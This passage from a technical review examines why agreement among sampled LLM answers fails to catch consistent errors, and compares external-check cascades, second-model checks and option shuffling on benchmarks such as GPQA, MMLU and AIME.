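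The gate treats the 70 questions and the 10 the same way because the copies agree on all of them. It therefore keeps the right answers to the 70 and the wrong answers to the 10. Taking more samples would identify more of the uncertain questions, but the copies would still agree on all 10 of the consistently wrong ones.

### How often models agree on a wrong answer

Real tests contain many questions on which a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. Ding analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered each GPQA question 50 times. On 77 per cent of the questions, at least 80 per cent of the samples agreed, and the agreed answer was wrong for 48 per cent of those questions. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was wrong in 39 per cent of such cases, or 28 per cent when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A few questions may have had wrong answer keys.

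The problem occurs in more than one company's models. In a smaller test on 48 of the questions, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least eight of ten samples on 88 per cent of them, and 36 per cent of those answers were wrong. The corresponding error rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cheaper model, was 20 per cent.

Tan and colleagues tested how well a detector based on agreement among samples separates wrong answers from right ones. They scored it by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. The detector scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent errors.

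Other signals have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Yoa and colleagues found that 14.5 per cent of answers were wrong even when every token had a probability of at least 0.99. They deliberately leave these errors alone, arguing that a confident model tends not to change its answer when criticised and that copies of it make the same mistakes. The results of Fan and colleagues fit this explanation. On the medical questions, full debate failed to correct errors on 11.5 per cent of questions, and the classifier had skipped nearly all of these (10.5 per cent of all questions). Skipping them lost no correct answers, but a user who takes agreement as proof would still trust the wrong ones.

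### Checking the answer from outside

An external check tests whether an answer works rather than how sure the model is. In May 2025, Gao and colleagues proposed a *cascade* in which a single agent answers first, a program checks the answer, and the question goes to a multi-agent system only if the answer fails. The table shows four of their seven tests with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its token counts weight output twice as heavily as input.

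| Benchmark | Single agent | Group | Cascade | Tokens: single / group / cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 526 / 8,837 / 1,056 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 79.6% | 80.8% | 84.4% | 371 / 1,971 / 773 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 22.3% | 23.0% | 32.4% | 603 / 3,144 / 3,046 |
| AIME | 25.0% | 38.3% | 38.3% | 4,010 / 81,159 / 64,879 |

The cascade saves most of the group's computation on easy benchmarks, because the single agent's answer usually passes the check, but it saves little on hard ones. However, the accuracy figures come from checking answers against the benchmark's own answer key or tests. The cascade is therefore right whenever either the single agent or the group is right, so its score is an upper limit that a real check may not reach. The comparison also needs a control in which the single agent tries again after a failed check.

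Where no such check exists, Gao and colleagues suggest having a model rate each question's difficulty before any agent answers it. On a mixture of GSM8K and AIME problems, this was about 2 per cent more accurate than sending every question to the group, at half the cost. A version that asked the model for a simple choice sent all 60 AIME problems to the group, but only 53 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. However, AIME problems come from a mathematics competition and GSM8K problems are school exercises, so telling them apart is much easier than finding the hard questions within one test.

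In the 100-item example, a perfect check would start 20 discussions, one for each wrong majority, and raise the total number of right answers to 84.4. About 70 per cent of the gain over the other gate comes from avoiding discussions that could overturn right majorities on disputed questions. The 10 consistently wrong questions add only half a right answer, because the check can detect that the copies are wrong but can't supply what they lack. Critics that run code may be more useful on these questions, because they combine a partial check with new evidence.

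### Asking a different model

If one model consistently gives the same wrong answer, a second model can expose the error by giving a different answer, which may be right. When Liu and colleagues replaced their two different models with copies of one, accuracy fell from 86.3 to 82.8 per cent on MMLU and from 54.0 to 48.0 per cent on GPQA. The MMLU score was then about the same as for a vote among three Qwen answers (82.6 per cent), but the method cost more to run. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from using two different models.

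But different models can make the same mistake. On MMLU, Liu and colleagues' models agreed at once on four fifths of the questions, and 7.8 per cent of those agreed answers were wrong. These wrong answers made up nearly half of all HCP-MAD's errors on MMLU.

Ding found that models' errors overlapped more on harder questions. GPT-4.1 was wrong on about half of 46 GPQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 46, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6, so a gate that compared GPT-4.1's answers with those of one of these models would have missed between a quarter and two fifths of its errors. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, a second model rarely repeated an error that the first made consistently. Their questions were open-ended, while GPQA offers only four options, which makes agreement on a wrong answer more likely.

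The second model doesn't have to answer the question. Tan and colleagues had it read the first model's answer and trained a small classifier on its internal activations. Combining this with a classifier on the first model's activations raised detection of consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88 when they tested on a different set of questions from the one used in training. Reading the answer takes less computation than generating a full solution, but the method requires access to both models' internal activations.

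On multiple-choice questions, changing the order of the options is a test that takes less computation. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same across orders on only 56 per cent, and that of GPT-4.1-mini's on 35 per cent. Some of the agreement in the original order therefore came from the position of the options. Shuffling also lowered accuracy, so a system that used this test to decide when to hold a discussion would also send some right answers to discussion.

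In the 100-item example, suppose a second model is right on 4 of the 10 questions that the first model consistently gets wrong, gives a different wrong answer on 3 and repeats the error on 3. It also misses 2 of the 70 easy questions. Holding a discussion whenever the two models disagree would add 9 discussions. If discussion corrected half of the 4 errors where the second model was right and lost a fifth of the 2 right answers it disputed, the net gain would be 1.6 right answers. The 3 shared errors would still not be discussed.

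Sending doubtful questions to another model also helps only if that model does better on them. Ding simulated a cascade that passed GPQA and AIME questions from cheaper to more expensive GPT-4.1 models when the sampled answers disagreed. The cascade reached at most 36 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4.1-mini reached 40 per cent by answering every question alone, because the most expensive model was no more accurate on the questions it received.
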